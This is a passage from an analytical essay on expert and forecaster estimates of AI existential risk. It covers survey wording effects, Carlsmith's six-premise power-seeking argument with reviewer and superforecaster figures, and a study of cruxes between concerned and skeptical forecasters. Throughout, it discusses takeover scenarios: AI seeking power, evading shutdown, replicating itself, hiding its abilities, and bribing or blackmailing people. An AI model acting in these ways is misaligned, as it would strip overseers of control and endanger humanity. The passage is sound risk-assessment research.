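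The 100-year limit had little effect. Perhaps respondents expected any catastrophe to happen within a century or didn't pay much attention to the clause. Respondents also gave safety research about the same priority as before when Grace and colleagues added an example about biased AI to their definition of it.

The fourth question is the most relevant to capability thresholds because it specifies a capability level. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

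The mean is little more than half the 16.2% for "future AI advances", even though these figures should, if anything, be higher than those in the table, since the question assumes very capable machines and allows for terrible outcomes other than extinction. The format may be responsible, because respondents who have to divide probability among five outcomes see the four alternatives and give some to each.

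The 5% includes any harm from systems built after high-level machine intelligence, because the question covers the long run, so it is not an estimate of what high-level machine intelligence itself could do. Those later systems could be far more capable: the median answer to a separate question was a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of that milestone.

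A 2019 survey set a lower bar. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defines human-level machine intelligence as machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Grace and colleagues report that the survey's median for "extremely bad" was 2%. This doesn't show that researchers consider the less capable machine less dangerous, because the three-percentage-point gap between the surveys is smaller than the gap between the "future AI advances" and "inability to control" wordings.

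### Percentages and odds

The largest effect comes from an experiment on the public. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates in different ways about the existential risk from AI. In one version, the graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that answers in the two versions differed by a factor approaching a million. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

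The examples and the odds format were introduced together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more, though both plausibly had an effect. A box for a percentage encourages whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is already 1 in 100, while the "1 in X" format has no such minimum. The lightning example also adds a very low anchor. The lower answers aren't necessarily better, because the frequency of lightning deaths isn't evidence about AI.

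Grace doubts that the effect undermines her survey. She argues that a researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of those were clumsy attempts to express a tiny number. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the impact of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures, although they must have come across other small risks while doing so.

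Her first argument works against rounding but is less effective against the possibility that many people have no number in mind until the form suggests a scale. The argument from experienced respondents is weaker, because people who find AI alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Grace and colleagues suspect that quantitative training would protect AI researchers from such a large swing. They could test this by giving half the respondents in a future round the version with odds and lightning.

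### The complaint about missing capabilities

The 2023 results led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that its scenarios didn't make clear what the hypothetical AI could do or when it could do it.

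Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't address van Erven's point about capabilities. In *FAQ*, she concedes that nobody knows exactly which "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind, which is a related weakness.

Van Erven is right about the three questions in the table, which left each respondent to imagine a capability level. His criticism is weaker for the fourth question, which defines the machine. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to participate, partly because some questions required respondents to assume that such a machine would be built. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to those questions could support alarming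 conclusions.

A researcher can't satisfy both critics, and one who wants to find thresholds has to side with van Erven. People can suppose that a machine exists without believing that it ever will. Dietterich's worry is reasonable about newspapers, which tend to drop the "suppose", but the remedy is better reporting.

In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected some of the missing detail by asking whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. But the researchers didn't ask how much each trait would raise the risk of extinction, so the answers about traits can't be linked to the answers about extinction.

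### How big a gap has to be

When one group of experts estimates a higher risk than another, the first thing to check is whether both groups answered the same question in the same format. If they did, wording can cause a gap only if the groups interpreted the question differently. It is therefore hard to blame wording alone for the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament.

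When two groups answer different questions in percentages, a gap of less than about twofold is almost no evidence that the groups disagree. AI Impacts produced gaps of that size between random halves and quarters of a single profession by varying the wording. A fourfold or fivefold gap is better evidence of real disagreement, but it is not conclusive, because AI Impacts tried only a handful of fairly similar wordings.

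Forecast dates need a wider margin of error. Changing the question format doubled the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence, and asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled it, from 24 years to 93. If one group expects human-level AI in 15 years and another in 50, the gap may come from how the question was worded rather than from any disagreement.

If one group answered in percentages and the other in odds with examples, wording could explain a gap of any size between their answers, at least among the public. The comparison is meaningless if one of the numbers is a forecast of how many panelists will vote for a scenario rather than a probability.

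At a recent public event at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the "future AI advances" question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. This gap is much larger than any AI Impacts produced by rewording. But the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, their question had an added parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded", and AI had improved for more than two years since the researchers answered. The main reason for the gap is probably that the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, though nobody has measured how much the ranges contributed.

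Researchers can avoid these rules of thumb by randomly assigning one of the two wordings to each person within each group. If the gap between the groups is the same size under both wordings, the difference in wording can't have caused it. This holds even for a gap of only a few percentage points, provided the samples are large enough to detect it.

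## A defined capability level followed by conditional steps: Carlsmith's argument put to reviewers and superforecasters

AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists and then to assess the long-run outcome for humanity directly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also started from a capability level, but he split the path to the outcome into five steps and gave a probability for each. Joseph Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. A dozen invited reviewers and a panel of superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for the same steps, so readers can see at which steps worried and unworried people disagree.

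### The capability level

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. The letters stand for three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political or military strategy, and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
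- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to work out roughly what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness because it plans its moves but has no model of anything beyond the board. A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use those predictions in its plans.

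A system can meet this definition without being good at everything. One that outperforms the best hackers and negotiators but can't design a bridge would qualify, and so would many smaller systems that meet the definition together. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low because he wanted a level that an AI must reach to be dangerous, even if some systems above it are harmless. He had not heard of a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

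### The six premises

The argument makes six claims about the years up to 2070. Each one after the first supposes that all the earlier ones are true:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
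4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's probabilities, in order, were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He called the estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

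Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his last five premises gives a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if APS systems become possible by 2070. This is one point on his curve of risk against capability. His 65% for the first premise is out of date because AI has advanced a great deal since 2021. A reader who now thinks APS systems are certain can replace it with 100% and keep the rest, though the other figures may need adjusting too, since systems that arrive early leave people less time to learn how to control them.

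The steps also partly separate feasibility from propensity. Premises 3 and 4 are largely about whether developers release systems that seek power. Premise 5 is conditional on their doing so and is about whether those systems would succeed. That is close to the feasibility question, though the answer also depends on how well people respond. However, the definition of an APS system sets only a minimum level of capability. The systems that cause a catastrophe in 2060 could be far more capable than that minimum, and forecasters don't have to say how capable they imagine those systems to be.

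### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Carlsmith published the invited reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Most of the 12 reviewers whose figures are public were philosophers or AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters go through the same argument.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered the questions individually. The published results list 10 of them as AI experts and 11 as non-experts. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and more superforecasters joined. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023, and the final figures are the medians of each person's latest forecast.

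| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Invited reviewers, median | Superforecasters, median, September 2022 | Superforecasters, median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
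| The six figures multiplied | 5.1% | 8.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 1% |

The reviewers' medians leave out skipped questions and, for steps 2 to 6, one reviewer who merged several steps.

In 2022, the AI experts among the superforecasters were not more worried overall than the non-experts. They were more pessimistic about alignment, with a median of 65% against 40%. But they gave a lower chance that a trillion-dollar failure would occur (13.5% against 40%) and that the loss of all human power would be an existential catastrophe (20% against about 95%). With 10 or 11 people in each group, some of these gaps may be due to chance.

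### Agreement until the damage starts

The superforecasters thought the first three steps, which create the conditions for a disaster, were twice as likely as Carlsmith did (their final medians multiply to 42%, his figures to 21%). But they thought the disaster was about 50 times less likely to follow from those conditions (their medians for the last three steps multiply to 0.5%, his figures to 25%).

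Disagreement about how soon AI will become capable therefore explains none of the gap. If Carlsmith had used the panel's 80% estimate for timelines, his total would have risen from 5% to 6%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives similar chances that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070: 10% on the superforecasters' figures and 14% on Carlsmith's. They disagreed most about the next step, from that damage to the disempowerment of everyone, which the superforecasters put at 5% and Carlsmith at 40%. Carlsmith himself stressed that this is a large step from a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But he thought a world with that much damage from misaligned AI would already be in serious trouble.

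A forecaster who reaches the fifth step has already supposed that misaligned systems have been deployed, are seeking power and have done enormous harm, so confidence in alignment research can't explain an answer of 5%. She must think either that the systems aren't capable enough to disempower humanity or that people would stop them after such a shock. The six probabilities don't show which she believes, but the difference matters for a threshold. She should raise her estimate for a more capable system if she doubts the systems' abilities, but might not if she trusts the human response.

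In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that hardly any AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. AI developers might pass through that range of capability in a weekend. If so, the threshold for a very costly accident is almost the threshold for takeover, and the probability at step 5 should be close to 100%. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this argument and was considering a higher figure.

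Soares and Carlsmith disagreed more about the human response. Soares expected people to waste any warning, just as he thought they had wasted Covid-19's warning about pandemics. Carlsmith thought that an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters.

### Reviewers with the same total and different curves

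The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad gave similar probabilities for timelines, 77% and 75%, so a survey about when dangerous AI will arrive would have shown them nearly agreeing. But their overall estimates were 65% and 0.00002%. Kokotajlo put alignment difficulty at 75% and disempowerment at 95%, while Thorstad put them at 0.1% and 0.5%.

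Conversely, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but like the invented Ana and Ben, they differed on how likely APS systems are to be possible. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that they would be possible by 2070, so his figures imply a 20% risk if they are possible (2% ÷ 10%). The engineer put that chance at 90%, which implies a conditional risk of about 2%. If a society refuses to accept a 10% chance of catastrophe, APS systems are past the threshold on Wallace's figures and well short of it on the engineer's.

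### Why the product and the overall answer differ

The superforecasters' final medians for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall answer was 1%. These figures can differ without contradiction because each median can come from a different person. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. One answers 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their overall probabilities are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

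The distortion can be upward or downward. The product of the medians was three times the median overall answer in the 2022 round and about three times for the invited reviewers. Most of the superforecasters in the 2022 round gave overall answers that roughly equaled the product of their own six figures.

A few people's answers were inconsistent. One superforecaster's steps multiply to about 0.007%, but their overall answer was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but their overall answer was 15%. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that could happen without one of the premises being true, or may have felt their figures for the steps were too low. The public spreadsheet gives individual answers only for 2022, so readers can't tell from it how much of the final gap came from inconsistency and how much from taking medians.

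The panel's overall answer of 1% is the better summary of its view of the total risk, while its medians for each step are better for locating disagreements. The choice greatly changes the point on the curve. Dividing by the panel's 80% for timelines gives a risk of 1.25% from the overall answer and 0.26% from the product of the medians, compared with Carlsmith's 7.9%.

### One panel, two capability levels

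Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The same panel gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, compared with 80% for APS systems. Both answers can be right because a system can excel at hacking and strategy while failing at much else. Taken at face value, they mean that in half of the futures where APS systems are possible by 2070, AGI still doesn't exist. Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap.

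The superforecasters' forecast for advanced AI can therefore double or halve depending on the definition used. The risk estimates differ as well. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, the panel put the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential through loss of control at 6%, about five times the 1.25% for APS systems. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the AGI question ran to 2200 and the APS question only to 2070. The extra 130 years, rather than the difference in capability, may account for much of the increase.

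Even people who answered about APS systems didn't all have the same system in mind. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, for two meanings of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith and the reviewer Ben Garfinkel could not agree on what counts as planning when they discussed the reviews. Soares used his own concept instead, an AI that can reason long and deeply enough to invent things such as lethal nanotechnology. That is probably a higher bar than Carlsmith's, so some of the gap between their estimates may come from the definition.

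### Samotsvety's higher numbers

Some good forecasters are less optimistic than the Good Judgment panel. Samotsvety (2022), a group whose members have strong records in online forecasting competitions, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weeks. Almost all of them seemed to put the probability of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or higher.

Eleven members then made formal forecasts. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The result was a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe comes before APS systems. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

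Samotsvety put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI exists by 2070, while the Good Judgment panel put it at 6%. Some of this gap comes from differences between the questions. Samotsvety's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse, and its AGI had to transform the world about as much as cheap AI that could replace all human labor. The group also recruited some members through social connections in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. But the five forecasters who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining still gave 23%. Forecasting skill alone is unlikely to explain the Good Judgment panel's low estimates, since another group of skilled forecasters gave estimates several times higher.

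In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) forecast the arrival of AGI again but with a new definition, which required a system that could pass as human under hostile questioning, in competition with a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. Any change in the forecast dates may therefore reflect the new definition as much as new evidence.

### Do long chains push estimates down?

Several critics thought that the six-step format had made everyone's estimates too low. People who are unsure about a claim tend to answer near 50%. Soares pointed out that six such answers multiply to about 1.6%, whatever the subject, while three multiply to 12.5%. He worried that Carlsmith's 5% was mostly a product of the format.

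The mistake, which he calls the multi-stage fallacy, is to underestimate the probabilities of the later steps. In a world where the first few premises have come true, something probably caused them, such as reckless developers or a very fast jump in capability. That cause would also make the next premises more likely, so their probabilities should often be close to 100%. Forecasters who don't fully imagine that world will set them too low.

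There is some evidence that this happens. In the discussion of the reviews, Garfinkel said he was surprised that his probabilities for the steps multiplied to only 0.4%, because he would have predicted a couple of percent. Carlsmith agreed that the format might have lowered the reviewers' numbers. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall answer was 65%. Soares got 77% from a three-step version of the argument and about 69% from all six steps. The effect seems to range from about a tenth for Soares to roughly fivefold for Garfinkel.

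In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, who organized Samotsvety's forecasts, also thinks Carlsmith's report should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. In his view, asking only how one particular catastrophe might happen makes survival look like the default.

Carlsmith had warned about these biases in the report, but he thought asking for the total directly is also risky, because people can forget how many things have to go wrong. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, since he was already used to the longer argument.

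Carlsmith also reworded the premises to describe survival, and got a 95% chance of it. Soares objected that this only restates the same argument, because humanity then survives if any single premise fails. He thought a fairer test would list several things that survival requires, such as 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied, correctly, that people might survive without having all three. His reply suggests that any such chain should include only steps that the outcome needs.

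Carlsmith's list fits that rule fairly well. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that premises 4 to 6 belong to practically any story in which power-seeking AI ends in catastrophe. The main stories he left out were those in which incentives are weak or alignment is fairly easy, and somebody deploys a dangerous system anyway. He doubted that these made up more than half of the risk. If they don't, including them would at most double his 5% estimate. Another commenter noted that good forecasters often split questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

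Carlsmith and the superforecasters all worked through the same six steps, so the format can't easily explain the gap between them. The tendency for estimates to move towards 50% doesn't explain a median of 5% for disempowerment either.

### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith said that the superforecasters' results had changed his view slightly. Their written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust numbers alone on questions decades away, where superforecasters have less of a proven record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. Later work on disagreements between concerned experts and skeptics met similar resistance to changing views.

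Carlsmith conceded that the panel's lower estimates should make him less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried. He also recognized that good forecasters may be better at weighing familiar considerations, a skill that wouldn't necessarily show in their written arguments. This possibility weakens his complaint that the reviews didn't persuade him.

His other reason was that the last premise is largely a matter of ethics. Whether a future run by AI systems would be a catastrophe depends on what makes a future good, and experience in predicting events such as elections is little help in judging that. But the two sides' estimates still differ widely without this premise. Based on the first five premises alone, the chance that humanity permanently loses power by 2070 is about 0.5% using the superforecasters' medians and 5.4% using Carlsmith's figures.

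## Which capability findings would change minds: the 2023 adversarial collaboration

The answers to Carlsmith's questions show at which step worried and unworried people disagree, but not what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for that evidence in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of structured argument between 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried.

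The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks. All had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed the researchers or other participants. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Three of the 11 people in the concerned group gave 10% or less.

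The researchers built the gap between the groups into the study, so its size doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The labels are also a little unfair to the skeptics, one of whom said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Eight weeks of argument

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

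Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Between calls, they argued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three attributed their change to the political response to AI that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4, so those three might well have moved just as far without the project.

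The stalemate doesn't seem to have come from the groups misunderstanding each other. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' case closely matched what the opponents had written themselves. Summarizing an argument is a fairly low bar, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding might take longer to reach, although 80 hours is already far more time than most surveys get from a participant.

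### How to measure a crux

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. All but one concerned events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't happen, since a person's overall estimate of catastrophe has to be the weighted average of the probabilities with and without the event.

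The first measure, value of information, captures how far someone expects the answer to move her own estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its scale with an imaginary concerned participant. The numbers are an illustration and not anybody's response. She puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%:

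0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average has to come out at 25%, because if she expected to end up less worried on average, she should be less worried already. A question is informative when the two possible estimates lie far from her current one and she thinks there is a real chance of moving a long way. With C for the crux event and U for the catastrophe, the formula is:

Value of information = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

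D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a forecaster's score should improve if she replaces her old probability with a new, correct one. Because it uses logarithms, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a rise from 15% to 18%.

The imaginary participant's question has a value of about 0.013. The most she could learn from any question is 0.244, by asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen, so her question is worth about 5% of the maximum. The researchers chose these numbers to match the real median concerned participant, whose most informative question was worth 5.3% of the maximum. For the median skeptic it was 9.5%, but the maximum was much smaller because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is already nearly certain that the catastrophe won't happen.

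The second measure, value of discrimination, is the size of two people's disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. The researchers call a crux convergent if this number is positive and divergent if it is negative. They calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

### The replication question

The best convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art models could "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The evidence had to come from real-world conditions or a close simulation.

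The median concerned participant thought this had a 25% chance of happening, and the median skeptic 1%. If it happened, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 22.8%. For 49 of the 121 pairs, this question reduced the expected disagreement more than any other, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions.

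Even so, it would reduce the disagreement very little. The researchers give the figures for the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if an evaluator makes the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30.3 points |
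| Risk if none does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the researchers took the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of about 22%. They put the expected gap after 2030 at 21.48 points, 5.35% smaller than today's. That percentage comes from the logarithmic measure; averaging the last two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. By either calculation, the best crux from eight weeks' work is expected to narrow the 23-point gap by only about one point.

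A finding of dangerous capabilities would widen the disagreement between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They can expect to converge only because both think such a finding is unlikely, and its absence would reassure Yael, bringing her view closer to Blake's.

If a society draws the line at a 5% chance of catastrophe, finding that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown wouldn't move the median participant in either group across it, since the median concerned participant is already above 5% and the median skeptic would stay below. If the line is 0.5%, the finding would move the median skeptic across. Some skeptics would move much further. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, and Kim from 0.02% to 5%, because a single mistake or malicious person might release a self-copying "AGI virus" that nobody could track down. For these two, the ability to replicate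 and avoid shutdown is close to a threshold in the ordinary sense.

The answers also reflect both what an AI can do and what discovering that ability would reveal about the world. Three of the 11 concerned participants would become less worried if an evaluator made the finding, including Ume, whose estimate would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system clever enough to pass the self-replication test would probably hide its abilities or use them to take over, so a system that openly demonstrated them would probably be aligned. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most participants seem to have considered everything the event would imply, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the capability itself.

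The required level of capability was also vague. One skeptic could imagine models meeting the conditions "in an underwhelming way". After publication, a reader asked whether evading deactivation meant renting servers from several cloud companies and replacing any copies that people shut down, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder. Two participants who gave the same probability may therefore have had different capabilities in mind.

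Bengio and colleagues describe later laboratory evidence of AI systems copying themselves, but a yes to the question also requires that a system acquire resources and survive shutdown attempts in realistic conditions.

### Findings that would have mattered less

The other questions help show which kinds of progress the two groups considered dangerous. The table gives each group's median answers to six questions, including the one about replication. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to average out to the group's overall estimate.

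| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds replication, resource acquisition and shutdown evasion | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Unasked, an AI writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 25% / 20% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
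| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters give at least 90% to technology that could cause extinction existing by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Both groups thought reliable programming was likely by 2030, but the median skeptic considered it irrelevant to the risk. By the study's measure, the median skeptic would also have learned nothing about the risk from an AI that solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Skeptics did respond to evidence that AI could escape human control or that somebody could build the means to kill everyone. Their estimate of the risk seems to stay nearly flat as AI gets better at intellectual work and to rise only when it gains these more specific powers.

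That reading needs some caution because the groups were tiny. When the researchers resampled the participants, they found that much of the order among the skeptics' questions was noise. Extra thinking time could also reverse an answer. One question was about two AI-caused disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% in the ten-minute version but 17% in the one-hour version, which is lower than their estimate if it didn't happen. Perhaps they had thought about how strongly governments would react.

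People can strongly disagree about what a milestone means, as they did with economic growth. The only question with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the skeptics 2%. For the concerned group, it was by far the most informative question, yet six of them would become less worried if such growth happened and five would become more worried. Such growth would imply extremely capable AI, but it might also imply that people had managed to control that AI.

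Each group's most informative question about the years before 2030 was about other people's risk estimates, not about AI itself. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median skeptic wouldn't react at all if the alignment researchers did so, which made that question the most divergent crux in the study. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably not planning to copy their peers. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too.

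### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what it could do

The two groups gave similar odds of "powerful AI" by 2100, with the skeptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. The study defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists.

If only AI of at least this level could cause the catastrophe, we can roughly estimate each group's risk if AI reaches this level by dividing its final estimate by these figures. This gives about 23% for the concerned group (20% ÷ 88%) and 0.13% for the skeptics (0.12% ÷ 90%), so almost none of the disagreement is about whether AI will reach that level by 2100. But "more than 95%" is only a minimum, and the groups expected very different things to come after it.

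The concerned group thought powerful AI might quickly improve itself into something far beyond human ability. The skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, as with self-driving cars. Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and have as much power over us as we have over other species. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". These dates don't measure danger directly, since some participants thought such a world could be a good one, but they suggest that the skeptics expected AI to take far longer to dominate people than to outperform them at most work.

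Physical ability was part of that distance. Skeptics expected robotics to lag behind reasoning and thought AI would need robots to gain power over things in the physical world. Some concerned participants replied that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do most of what it needed through computers.

The groups also disagreed about whether even a very capable AI could kill everyone. Skeptics pointed to places such as Iqaluit, a Canadian town that outsiders can reach only by air or sea, and to the millions of subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea. Gus thought that an all-out nuclear war was highly likely to kill 60% of humanity but unlikely to kill 99.99%. Concerned participants answered that a superintelligent system would find methods that humans can't imagine. One of them, Vincent, thought a much less capable system could be enough. He said that an AI that could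 copy itself and had some agency "need not be particularly smart except in the domain of cyber". This is one of the study's few direct statements of a capability threshold, and it describes a system well short of the "powerful AI" that both groups expected.

Other disagreements had little to do with capability. Skeptics accepted that an AI could have goals that led it to kill people but saw no good reason to expect such goals. They also trusted society to respond. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, whether because of high costs, a collective decision or something else. The concerned group put the chance at 4%.

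Gus's figures give some idea of how these reasons combine. Gus, a skeptic, thought there was about a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction, but put the overall risk by 2100 at 0.5%. If both numbers reflect the same beliefs, Gus gave only about a 3% chance (0.5% ÷ 15%) to everything else the catastrophe requires, including someone building such an AI in time and the AI succeeding. In that case, doubts about timing and feasibility lowered Gus's estimate more than doubts about motive did.

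A longer horizon brings the groups much closer. The researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' periods add up to more than their total because each figure is a separate median.) These outcomes include deliberate misuse, so the figures aren't estimates of misalignment alone. Still, most skeptics evidently didn't think AI would always be too weak to do terrible harm. Many apparently thought it would become strong enough after 2100, so a survey that stops in 2100 makes them look more dismissive than they are.

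### Conditional trees

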